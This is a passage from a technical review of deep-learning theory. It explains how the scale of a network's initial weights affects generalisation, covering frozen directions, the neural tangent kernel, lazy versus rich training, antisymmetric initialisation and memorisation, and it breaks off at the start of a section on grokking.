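Above $\alpha = 1$, the initial variance drops out because the examples cover every direction and training eventually overwrites all the initial weights. This can take a long time when $\alpha$ is close to 1. For large $N$, the smallest nonzero $\lambda$ is $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$, so the initial weight in the slowest direction decays with a time constant of about $6\tau$ at $\alpha = 2$ and about $420\tau$ at $\alpha = 1.1$. A student with slightly more examples than weights can therefore still retain much of its initial weights when training stops.

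The smallest $\lambda$ also explains why noise is most harmful near $\alpha=1$. The student's fitted noise has variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2/\lambda$ in each direction, which is very large when $\lambda$ is close to zero. Well below $\alpha=1$, the remaining directions have a $\lambda$ of exactly zero, so no noise enters them. The frozen subspace therefore protects a large model from overfitting if its initial weights are small.

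All this assumes that training passes repeatedly through a fixed set of examples. In a single pass through an endless stream of varied data, new examples would reach every direction.

### Why early stopping is not enough

People often stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. Stopping early has no effect on the error in the frozen directions, because that error stays the same throughout training. It can help in the other directions, but much less if the initial weights are large.

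In a single direction with $\lambda = 1$, where the teacher and the noise both have variance 1, the error at the end of training is 1 whatever the initial weights. Errors here exclude the noise in new outputs, which no student can predict. A student that starts at zero reaches its lowest error, 0.5, if it stops after $0.69\tau$. With an initial variance of 4, the lowest error is 0.83, reached after $1.79\tau$. This student has to train longer to reduce the effect of its initial weights, and by then it has fitted more of the noise.

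When the initial weights are small, early stopping performs nearly as well as any method can. Advani and Saxe compared it with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights. When the data, noise and teacher weights are Gaussian, no algorithm has a lower expected error than L2 regularisation with the right penalty. Early stopping came within 3% of that error for students whose weights started at zero, but did considerably worse for students with large initial weights.

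With plain gradient descent, the initial weights permanently affect the solution. L2 regularisation removes this dependence in this model because the penalty pulls every weight towards zero, including those that no training example affects.

### Adding a hidden layer

The simplest nonlinear extension keeps a random hidden layer fixed and trains only the output weights. The hidden units then serve as the inputs. With more hidden units than examples, training never changes some combinations of output weights.

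In the journal version, Advani and Saxe split the final error of such a network into parts. The approximation error would remain even with unlimited data, because the fixed hidden units cannot express the target exactly. The overfitting error comes from having a finite sample. The null-space error comes from the frozen directions, where the network cannot learn the output weights it needs. Random initial output weights add another piece to the null-space error,

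$$\sigma_0^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(Q\,C\,Q),$$

where $C$ describes how the hidden units vary together over all possible inputs, and $Q$ keeps only the frozen directions. The expression measures how strongly new inputs excite the directions that the training examples missed.

To test this, they generated 50 noise-free examples from a teacher with 20 hidden ReLU units and trained students with 10 or 200 hidden units. Large initial output weights did not harm the student with 10 units. The student with 200 units has at least 150 frozen directions, and its error rose with the initial variance because the null-space error grew.

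Width alone does not harm generalisation. In another simulation, the teacher had 30 hidden units and produced 300 examples with as much noise as signal. The students had up to 16,326 hidden units, and their output weights started at zero. The largest student had the lowest test error with early stopping, while a student with about 60 hidden units did best without it.

Advani and Saxe also trained both layers, on similar artificial data and on 1,024 handwritten sevens and nines, and large networks again did well. But the initial weights in these larger simulations were close to zero. The results support the claim that very large networks can generalise from small initial weights, but they do not measure how much large initial weights would have hurt when both layers were trained.

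### Deep linear networks

For a deep linear network with a single output, Advani and Saxe reduce the training equations to $N+1$ numbers. When the initial weights are small, the later layers act together as one factor $u$, and the first layer supplies a weight $z_i$ for each input direction. The network's end-to-end weight in that direction is $u z_i$, and

$$\tau\frac{dz_i}{dt} = u\,(\tilde s_i - u\lambda_i z_i),$$

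where $\tilde s_i$ is the correlation between the outputs and the inputs along direction $i$. The shared factor $u$ produces the slow start that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had found. If no training input has a component along direction $i$, both $\lambda_i$ and $\tilde s_i$ are zero, so $z_i$ stays where it started. From this Advani and Saxe conclude that large initial weights harm deep linear networks as they harm shallow ones.

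The reduction is a good approximation only for small initial weights, so it can't be used to estimate how large the error from large ones would be. But the freezing occurs in any fully connected network, linear or not, whose training inputs don't span the whole input space. Each gradient step changes the first layer's weights by multiples of the training inputs, so the component of those weights perpendicular to all the inputs never changes. If there are more examples than input components, there may be no perpendicular directions left, even in a network with far more weights than examples.

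Unlike in the shallow case, the later layers amplify the frozen weights along with the useful ones. Although $z_i$ is constant, its effect on the output is $u z_i$, and $u$ usually grows a great deal when a network starts small.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, extended the analysis to many outputs. They gave every mode of the untrained student the same end-to-end strength $\varepsilon$. With $N$ inputs, $N$ outputs and $P < N$ examples, the frozen modes increase the test error by $(N-P)\,\varepsilon^2$ divided by the sum of the teacher's squared mode strengths. With $N = 100$, $P = 50$ and one teacher mode of strength 3, the increase is 0.06 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 5.6 for $\varepsilon = 1$. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. In their calculation, each mode has its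 own path through the network, so nothing amplifies the frozen ones. The calculation matched their simulations both with more examples than inputs and with fewer.

### Cancelling the initial output

In the shallow model, subtracting the untrained student's output removes the harm from large initial weights. The prediction becomes $wx - w(0)x$, and in the case with half as many examples as weights, the error is then 0.5 for every initial variance.

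Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) worked out the same idea for deep networks in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. Their theory covers lazy training, where the network behaves like a linear model. Let $h_0$ be the function that the untrained network computes, and let $F[Y]$ be the function that the same network would learn from the targets $Y$ if its output started at zero. Training has to change the outputs on the training inputs $X$ from $h_0(X)$ to $Y$. Because $F$ is linear in the targets, the final function is

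$$h_0 + F[Y - h_0(X)] = F[Y] + \big(h_0 - F[h_0(X)]\big).$$

The bracket is the part of the initial function that the network could not have learned from that function's values at the training inputs. It is zero on the training examples but generally not elsewhere. If the initial function is random with mean zero, the bracket adds its mean square to the test error on average. In the shallow linear model this mean square is $\sigma_0^2(1-\alpha)$, which is the extra term that Advani and Saxe found. Zhang and colleagues argue that in deep networks the part that survives training consists mainly of rapid fluctuations, because networks tend to fit training data with smooth functions.

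Shrinking the weights would also make $h_0$ small. But it would shrink the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as well, and the kernel determines how fast a lazy network learns. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose antisymmetric initialisation. They make two copies of the network with identical initial weights $\theta_0$ and train

$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,h(x,\theta) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,h(x,\theta').$$

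At the start the copies cancel exactly, but training then pushes them in opposite directions, so they do not stay equal. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, because the factor $1/\sqrt2$ enters it squared and the minus sign disappears. The two halves add up to the original kernel, so the network learns at its original rate, though it has twice as many weights.

Chizat and Bach had earlier proposed a "doubling trick" that needs less computation. It duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights, which also makes the initial output zero. But the backpropagated signals from the two halves cancel at the shared layers below, so those layers receive no gradient at first. Zhang and colleagues show that the kernel contributions of the last two layers double while those of all earlier layers vanish.

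They tested antisymmetric initialisation on three tasks:

- For ten points on the curve $\sin(4x)$, they used two hidden layers of 5,000 units and initial weights ten times as large as Glorot and Bengio's rule prescribes. The ordinary network fitted the points but fluctuated between them, as the formula predicted. The antisymmetric one gave a flatter curve, and its training error fell much faster.
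- For Boston house prices, with 400 training and 106 test cases, they used one hidden layer of 100,000 units and weights five times the usual size. The antisymmetric network again learned faster and had a much lower test error.
- For handwritten digits, they used four hidden layers of 400 units, a more ordinary network that the theory does not strictly cover. With the antisymmetric start, training and test accuracy both passed 90% after one epoch.

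The gain in speed fits the theory, because cancellation leaves the kernel unchanged but the network no longer has to unlearn a large initial output before it fits the targets. In the first task, the weights were ten times too large in each of three layers, which made that output about a thousand times larger. At ordinary scales the benefit should be smaller. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with and without cancellation, rather than large initial weights with small ones. Their experiments show that cancellation reduces the harm from large initial weights, but they don't show whether the network then generalises as well as one that started with small weights.

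*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2024) derives how slowly a lazy network's error falls with more data when its initial output is not cancelled. With $n$ examples and $d$ input components, the error falls only as $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even if the target is very smooth and training stops at the best time. With 100 input components, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 6%. A mirrored start, which makes the initial output zero, avoids this limit. The paper also presents the result as a reason to doubt how well NTK theory describes real networks.

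### What cancellation leaves behind

Cancellation cannot supply missing information, so half of the teacher in the first example stays unknown. It also works less well when the layers change substantially during training. Consider a network with one hidden unit,

$$\hat y = u\,(z_1x_1 + z_2x_2).$$

Suppose that $x_2$ is zero in every training example and that the target is always $x_1$. All three weights start at 0.1. Training raises $u$ and $z_1$ to 1 but doesn't change $z_2$, so the network's response to $x_2$, which should be zero, grows from 0.01 to 0.1. Subtracting the initial output removes only the original 0.01 and leaves an error of about 0.09.

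Starting all three weights at 0.01 works much better, because the final response to $x_2$ is then 0.01 without subtracting the initial output. By the two-layer formula, this doubles the time to half learning, from 2.3 to 4.6 units. So in this small network, smaller initial weights still improve generalisation but slow training, and subtracting the initial output hardly changes that trade-off.

In wide lazy networks the later layers barely change, so this amplification is negligible and cancelling the initial output removes the initial function's entire contribution. But antisymmetric initialisation is designed to preserve the kernel, so it also keeps the features given by the random initial weights. If those features suit the task badly, the network will still generalise badly, even though its initial output is zero.

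## How the initial scale decides whether a network learns features

Large initial weights can also keep a network from learning new features, even if its initial output is cancelled.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(x,w)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$, and let $\nabla f(x,w)$ be the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. A gradient step on a training example $x'$ with right answer $y'$ adds $2\eta\,(y'-f(x',w))\,\nabla f(x',w)$ to the weights. If the step is small, the output on another input $x$ changes by

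$$\Delta f(x) \approx 2\eta\,\big(y'-f(x',w)\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x,w)\cdot\nabla f(x',w).$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

The kernel depends on the weights, so it usually changes during training. Close to the initial weights $w_0$, however, a first-order expansion approximates the network:

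$$f(x,w) \approx f(x,w_0) + \nabla f(x,w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights. Its features are the initial slopes, which can depend on $x$ in a complicated way but stay fixed during training. Training is lazy if the network stays close to this linear model throughout, so that the kernel stays nearly constant. It is rich if the slopes and the kernel change substantially.

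A chain of two weights, $\hat y = w_2w_1x$, shows both kinds of training. Both weights start at $a$, and we subtract the initial output so that the prediction starts at zero. To reach a target of 1 on the input $x=1$, the weights must grow from $a$ to $\sqrt{a^2+1}$. If $a=10$, they grow by 0.5%, and the kernel $w_1^2+w_2^2$ rises from 200 to 202. If $a=0.1$, they grow tenfold, and the kernel rises from 0.02 to 2.02. Training is therefore lazy when $a=10$ and rich when $a=0.1$, although the task and the initial prediction are the same.

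### Why large weights make training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a general criterion by comparing two effects of a single gradient step. The step lowers the training error $E$ by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla E\|^2/E$. It also changes the network's slopes, by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla E\|\,\|\nabla^2 f\|/\|\nabla f\|$, where $\nabla^2 f$ contains the second derivatives. Training is lazy if the error falls a lot while the slopes hardly change. For the squared error, this is guaranteed when

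$$\kappa = \|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial output. In the chain above, $\kappa = 1/(2a^2)$, which is 0.005 for $a=10$ and 50 for $a=0.1$.

In a ReLU network with $D$ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^D$, its first derivatives with respect to the weights by $\lambda^{D-1}$ and its second derivatives by $\lambda^{D-2}$. The ratio of derivatives in $\kappa$ therefore shrinks as $\lambda^{-D}$, so doubling the weights of a ten-layer network makes the ratio about a thousand times smaller. Increasing the weights this way makes training lazy if the initial output is zero or stays moderate. Otherwise $\|f_0-y\|$ grows as $\lambda^D$ and offsets the smaller ratio.

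Increasing the width has a similar effect, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Chizat and colleagues showed that a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its $m$ units divided by $\sqrt m$ becomes lazy as $m$ grows, but it need not become lazy if the sum is divided by $m$ instead.

In lazy training, the training error is guaranteed to fall exponentially if the linear model can fit the data and the scale is large enough. Chizat and colleagues note that this speed comes "at the cost of recovering a linear method". Some guarantees of this kind may not require lazy training. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved exponential convergence for two-layer networks with smooth units from initial weights that "possibly" avoid lazy training. Their proof lets the slopes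 change, as long as they don't come close to losing the ability to fit every example.

Exponential convergence can also be slow in practice, because the rate depends on the direction that the kernel fits most slowly. Chizat and colleagues forced two wide convolutional networks into the lazy regime by multiplying their outputs by ten million, and trained them on CIFAR-10. (Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image.) The lazy VGG-11 reached 61.0% accuracy on the training images and 61.7% on the test images, while the ordinary one reached 99.9% and 89.7%. The lazy network had more than enough weights to fit the data, but its linear model was so badly conditioned that training stalled, so the gap in test accuracy is partly due to its failure to fit the training images.

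Chizat and colleagues isolate generalisation better in a small experiment with artificial data. A teacher network with three hidden ReLU units labelled 1,000 inputs with 100 components each, and student networks with 50 hidden units trained on them. The doubling trick kept the students' initial output at zero at every scale. The test error still rose with the initial scale, until it levelled off at the error of the linear model. The researchers also recorded the lowest test error during each run, to make sure that training for too long was not the cause. The students' hidden units turned towards the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the weights were large.

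### A network that can choose between two kinds of solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly which solution a simple network finds at each initial scale. Their diagonal linear network gives every input its own path to the output:

$$\hat y = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

All the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $a$, so every coefficient $\beta_i$ starts at zero and the initial output does not depend on $a$.

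The slope of the error with respect to $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$ itself, so the weights grow and shrink exponentially: $u_i = a\,e^{s_i}$ and $v_i = a\,e^{-s_i}$. The exponent $s_i$ adds up, over the whole of training, each example's error multiplied by its input $x_i$. This gives

$$\beta_i = 2a^2\sinh(2s_i).$$

An ordinary linear model started at zero would have coefficients proportional to sums of this kind. The diagonal network passes them through the hyperbolic sine, which is almost linear near zero and grows exponentially further out. If $a$ is large, tiny exponents are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like the ordinary model. If $a$ is small, the exponents have to become large, so a coefficient with a modestly larger $s_i$ than the others ends up with a far larger $\beta_i$.

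Suppose the only training example has inputs $(1, 0.5)$ and right answer 1. Many pairs of coefficients fit it. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second input. The formula gives the following solutions.

| Initial weight $a$ | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
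| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If training reaches zero error, the coefficients are those that minimise

$$Q_a(\beta) = a^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{a^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2,$$

among all coefficients that fit the data. For small $z$, $q$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $a$ leads to the least sum of squares. For large $z$, $q$ grows only slightly faster than $|z|$, so as $a$ goes to zero the solution approaches the least sum of absolute values.

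Minimising the sum of absolute values favours sparse rules, which use only a few inputs. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, generalising well this way takes a number of examples proportional to about $r\log d$, while minimising the sum of squares takes a number proportional to $d$. The difference is large when only five of 10,000 inputs matter, and a network with large initial weights can then fit every training example while learning almost nothing about the rule.

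The initial weights may have to be extremely small. If the inputs in the example are $(1, 0.9)$ instead of $(1, 0.5)$, the two exponents stay close together, and $a$ has to be about 0.00001 before the second coefficient falls below 0.1. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the network sometimes needs an exponentially small $a$ to come close to the least sum of absolute values. In their simulations, however, a much larger $a$ was enough when there were slightly more examples than the minimum.

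They describe the result as a tension between generalisation and optimisation, since small weights also start the network near the saddle point at zero, which slows training. The delay is mild in this two-layer model. Lowering $a$ from 0.1 to 0.00001 extends the wait from 2.3 to 11.5 time units, according to the waiting-time formula for two layers.

Deeper diagonal networks have the same two limits, but they approach the sparse one at much larger initial weights. With three layers and inputs $(1, 0.9)$, initial weights of 0.1 bring the second coefficient down to 0.14. A two-layer network needs initial weights of about 0.00009 to get the same result. The extra layer doesn't make training faster in this example, since the waiting-time formulas give about 10 time units for three layers and 9 for two.

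### Width and real networks

Whether training is lazy depends on the network's width as well as its end-to-end strength. Woodworth and colleagues also studied two-layer linear networks, which multiply two weight matrices. With $k$ hidden units and initial weights of standard deviation $a$, each entry of the product is typically about $a^2\sqrt k$, but the switch between lazy and rich training depends on $a^2k$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt k$. If the entries of the product start at about 0.1, then $a^2k$ is 1 for 100 hidden units and 10 for 10,000, so two networks with equally small initial outputs can train in different regimes.

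In a test of this, a network had to reconstruct a 10-by-10 matrix of rank one from 60 of its 100 entries. When $a^2k$ was well below 1, the network found a solution of nearly minimal complexity. When it was well above 1, training left the other 40 entries at their initial values.

They then trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, tuning the learning rate separately for each initial scale. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. The test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice as large as He and colleagues' rule prescribes, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times as large. Training only the output layer, on top of fixed random features, gave 2.7%, so the network with very large initial weights gained little from training its hidden layer. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

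In all their experiments, the standard scale gave good test error and was close to the point where training becomes lazy. They recommend using the largest initial weights that still generalise well. If they are right, standard initialisation is already near a reasonable compromise, and the conflict between fast training and good generalisation is sharpest for tasks that need much smaller weights than usual.

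### Classification and the cost of leaving the lazy regime

The results so far concern the squared error, which a network can bring to zero. Classifiers usually minimise a loss such as cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the network can always lower it further by making its scores larger. Earlier work showed that if training continues forever, any finite initial scale leads to a rich solution. This seems to remove the problem of large initial weights.

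Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, calculated how long one would have to wait. They studied diagonal networks with $D$ layers, initial weight $a$ and an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when the loss is small. To reach a loss of $\epsilon$, the network needs scores of roughly $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. As long as these are much smaller than $a^D$, the weights have hardly changed relative to their initial size, and training is still lazy. The network leaves the lazy regime when

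$$\ln\frac1\epsilon \approx a^D.$$

For two layers and $a=100$, this requires a loss of about $10^{-8700}$, and getting close to the rich limit requires a loss with about four million zeros after the decimal point. Even from $a=1$, a network in one simulation by Moroshko and colleagues came close to that limit only at a loss of about $10^{-434}$. At a loss of $10^{-10}$, which is already very low by practical standards, the scores are only about 23. Such a network is at neither extreme, and they conclude that neither limit describes the solutions people obtain in practice.

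Small weights reduce the accuracy needed for a rich solution but slow down the start. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the loss after time $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+2D^2a^{2D-2}\gamma^2t},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how cleanly a linear rule can separate the two classes. Making $a$ ten times smaller increases the time this bound allows by a factor of 100 with two layers and 10,000 with three. The bound also shows why waiting for a rich solution from large weights is hopeless: it guarantees only that the loss falls as $1/t$, and the simulations reached much lower losses by dividing each gradient by the current loss.

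In classification, a network with large initial weights therefore reaches a lazy solution quickly but takes impractically long to reach a rich one. A late switch from lazy to rich learning is one proposed explanation of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data.

### Routes that the network never practised

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) shows most clearly that the features a network learns can matter more than how well it fits the training data. Its network has several groups of inputs and several groups of outputs, all connected through the same hidden layers. On each example, switches set by hand turn on one input group and one output group, and the network has to carry the information from one to the other. Each pairing of an input group with an output group is called a route. In training, each input group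 is paired with only some of the output groups, so the remaining routes never appear in training.

To succeed on a route it was not trained on, the network needs a shared internal code, in which every input group maps the same item to the same hidden pattern. An output group that can decode this pattern from one input group can then decode it from all of them.

Saxe and colleagues trained the network from a range of initial scales. All the networks reached zero training error, and those that started with large weights learned rapidly, with smooth exponential learning curves. But only those that started with small weights also succeeded on routes they had not been trained on. Inspection of the hidden layers showed that, in networks with large initial weights, each input group kept its own random code throughout training, so an output group that had learned to read one code could not read another.

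When the initial weights are small, a network develops a shared code because that is the fastest solution to learn. Suppose each of $M$ input groups is trained with $K$ output groups, giving $KM$ trained routes from input to output. Only $K$ of these routes use the weights leaving a given input group, but all $KM$ use the weights between the shared hidden layers, which therefore receive gradients from every route and grow faster. A separate solution for each route would fit the training data equally well, but it grows more slowly. The advantage of sharing depends on training enough routes. Networks with ten input groups and ten output groups reliably learned the shared code once training covered about 40% of the possible routes.

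Moderately small weights were enough. In one simulation with seven input groups and seven output groups, a network that started at a fifth of the scale in Glorot and Bengio's rule generalised perfectly to the unpractised routes. Saxe and colleagues also found the effect of scale with real images, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rotated the images differently for each input group and permuted the labels differently for each output group. Networks performed well on practised routes at every initial scale, but on unpractised routes only when they started from small weights.

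This is a harder test than ordinary generalisation because the unpractised routes do not come from the same source as the training data. The switches also indicate which information is relevant, which most networks have to learn. Within this design, though, large weights train quickly and generalise badly, and a leftover initial output is not the cause of the poor generalisation.

### When the weights are too small

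Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that, unlike in the examples above, smaller is not always better for standard image classifiers, even with enough time to train. They trained VGG19 and three residual networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They multiplied the output by a constant $c$ and divided the learning rate by $c$, rather than changing the initial weights. A smaller $c$ makes training richer, much as smaller initial weights do.

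They varied $c$ and the learning rate together, kept only settings in which every run exceeded 99% training accuracy, and recorded each network's best test accuracy. For all four networks, the best $c$ lay in the middle of the range. One network's best test accuracy was 53.57% at the usual setting of $c=1$ and 59.76% at $c=1/16$. Reducing $c$ further lowered the accuracy. These results contradict the ideas that the richest training is always best and that standard settings are close to ideal.

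Choosing $c$ well helped more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ten dog breeds and controlled how many independent ways the pictures could vary. The more ways there were, the more accuracy a network lost by using the wrong $c$.

To explain the decline at very small scales, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two clouds of points. When the initial weights are small, the hidden units first turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, and the loss falls appreciably only afterwards. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this phase lasts and the more exactly the units line up with the average. But the average of a limited sample differs from the true centre of the class, and the researchers call the resulting error over-alignment.

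Suppose the sample average points 20 degrees away from the true direction. With extremely small initial weights, the network ends up almost exactly on the average and keeps the 20-degree error. With somewhat larger weights, it might end up anywhere within 25 degrees of the average, so it could reach the true direction but could also end up 45 degrees away from it. Increasing the weights further widens this range and allows more overfitting, so the best scale balances the error from following the sample average against the error from overfitting.

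The proof gives only an upper limit on the error, so it cannot establish on its own that an intermediate scale is best, though the paper's simulations of the two errors did show such an optimum. The analysis also assumes that training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes in opposing directions, which may not be true of real images. With abundant data, the sample average approaches the true direction and the best scale in the model goes to zero. Over-alignment is therefore a problem of limited data, which is also when Advani and Saxe recommend small weights.

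A smaller initial scale makes training richer, but richer training generally takes more steps. Below the scale that gives the best test accuracy, increasing the scale therefore improves both speed and accuracy. The two aims conflict only above that scale, where a further increase speeds up training but lowers test accuracy.

### Tasks that favour lazy training

For some combinations of task and architecture, the lazy end of the range is best. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, report that lazy training gave very wide fully connected networks lower test error on three standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They credit the observation to earlier work, including Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*.

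This seems to contradict the MNIST experiment of Woodworth and colleagues, in which a fully connected network generalised better from small weights, but the two studies used different lazy networks. Petrini and colleagues computed the lazy solution directly from the kernel of an infinitely wide network, so it contains no random initial output. Woodworth and colleagues multiplied the weights of a finite network by 50 or more and do not describe cancelling its initial output. Part of the extra error they measured may therefore come from initial output that training failed to remove, rather than from the lack of new features.

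Petrini and colleagues attribute the advantage of lazy training to its smoother solutions. In rich training from small weights, the hidden units of a two-layer network gather in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. Each ReLU direction puts a kink in the network's output. A lazy network keeps its units spread over all directions, so its output is smoother. If the target function also varies smoothly in every direction, the kinks in the rich network's output are errors.

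They calculated the consequences for random target functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. With $n$ examples, the test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{\min(2d,\,2\nu)}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{rich}} = \frac{\min(d+2,\,2\nu)}{d-1},$$

and $\nu$ is larger for smoother targets. For rough targets the two exponents are equal. For very smooth targets in five dimensions they are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 in lazy training and 56 in rich training. The calculation relies on approximations, but simulations agreed with it. Rich training was at a disadvantage even when the target was simply the number 1 everywhere on the sphere.

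The opposite holds when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input. Rich training then turns the hidden units towards those directions and ignores the others, as it did with the three-unit teacher of Chizat and colleagues. Images have both properties. Pixels near the edge often do not matter, which favours rich training. But slightly stretching or bending a picture does not change what it shows, and a fully connected network needs units in many directions to represent this.

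To see which effect matters more, Petrini and colleagues compared how strongly a network's output responds to small deformations of an image and to random noise of the same size. On all three image datasets, lazy networks were less sensitive to deformations relative to noise, which fits their lower test error. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the theory.

Convolutional networks usually do better with rich training on the same kinds of images. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often start out sensitive to deformations and become insensitive to them during training. It was still unexplained why learning features makes these networks smoother but makes fully connected ones less smooth.

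The conflict between speed and generalisation therefore depends on whether learning new features helps with the task. For a fully connected network on a smooth task, a lazy start with its initial output cancelled can be both faster and more accurate. For sparse rules, shared codes and convolutional image classifiers, richer starts give better solutions, but training takes longer to begin.

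## Experiments in which networks fit fast and generalise badly or late

In the MNIST experiment of Woodworth and colleagues, very large initial weights lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point. Other networks fit every training example but do no better than guessing on new ones, and some begin to generalise only long after they have fitted the training data.

### Pure memorisation

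Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, moved networks from good generalisation to pure memorisation by changing only the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the first layer's initial weights. They trained two-layer networks, mostly with 1,024 hidden units, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They usually raised $\sigma$ in tenfold steps and kept the output layer's initial weights at Glorot and Bengio's scale. Training used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, and nearly every run continued until the network classified all the training images correctly.

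With sine hidden units, test accuracy fell to chance level (10% on CIFAR-10) as $\sigma$ rose. With ReLU units, it fell less and then levelled off. Accuracy declined in the same way in networks with four layers.

The sine network fails because a sine unit with large weights oscillates rapidly as its input changes, so even similar images produce unrelated values. If each unit also has a random constant term, the average similarity between the hidden patterns of two images $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to

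$$e^{-\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2/2}.$$

For two images at a distance of 10, this factor is 0.995 when $\sigma=0.01$, 0.61 when $\sigma=0.1$ and about $10^{-22}$ when $\sigma=1$. At the largest scale, a training step on one image has almost no effect on the output for any other. The network can still fit the images one by one, but it learns nothing that carries over to a new one. (Mehta and colleagues state the same expression as an upper limit for their own network, which has no constant terms. That limit fails for exactly opposite inputs, but photographs rarely come in such pairs.)

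This explanation cannot work for ReLU units, because multiplying the first layer's weights by $c$ multiplies all the scores by $c$ and leaves the class with the highest score unchanged. Mehta and colleagues trace the effect to the loss instead. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities, and its slope with respect to each score is the probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). If the scores are tiny and there are ten classes, every probability is 0.1, so every image in a class has a slope of −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. If the scores are huge, nearly all the probability goes to one class, and the slopes depend on which class that is. The slopes for two images of a cat, one mistaken for a ship and the other for a frog, then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 1.

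To measure this loss of agreement, Mehta and colleagues define the gradient alignment

$$\Omega = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{i\ne j}\,[\,g_i\cdot g_j\,]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i\|\big)^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. They compute it within each class and average over the classes. It is 1 if all the gradients in a class are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the squared error, $g_i\cdot g_j$ is the NTK between the two examples multiplied by their errors, so $\Omega$ shows how far learning one example helps with others of its class. Alignment and test accuracy fell together as $\sigma$ rose, on all three datasets. That is a correlation, though the sine calculation gives a reason to expect it.

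All these runs used the same learning rate, which might have been wrong for the large weights. Mehta and colleagues checked this for the sine network on CIFAR-10 by varying the first layer's rate separately. With $\sigma=1$, the network memorised the training data over a wide range of rates and failed to fit it at higher rates, so a poor choice of learning rate does not explain the sine result.

The ReLU result is more fragile. Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the scores by a "temperature" that grows with the weights, which keeps the slopes of the loss unchanged. If the first layer and the temperature are both $c$ times larger, the network computes the same function as before, but each step changes the first layer by a fraction $c^2$ times smaller. Multiplying that layer's learning rate by $c^2$ as well makes the network train exactly like the one with small weights. In a two-layer ReLU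 network, the harm from a larger first layer therefore comes entirely from keeping the loss and the learning rate fixed. No such correction exists for sine units, because larger weights change the function in a way that rescaling the scores cannot undo.

The initial output may also contribute to the ReLU result, since it grows with $\sigma$ and nothing in the experiment cancels it. The experiment measures how much large initial weights reduce accuracy, but gives little evidence on how much small ones would slow training.

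### Grokking

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in networks that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. The network trains on some of the $p^2$ possible sums and is tested on the rest. It soon gets all the training sums right while doing no better than chance on the others, and much later its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

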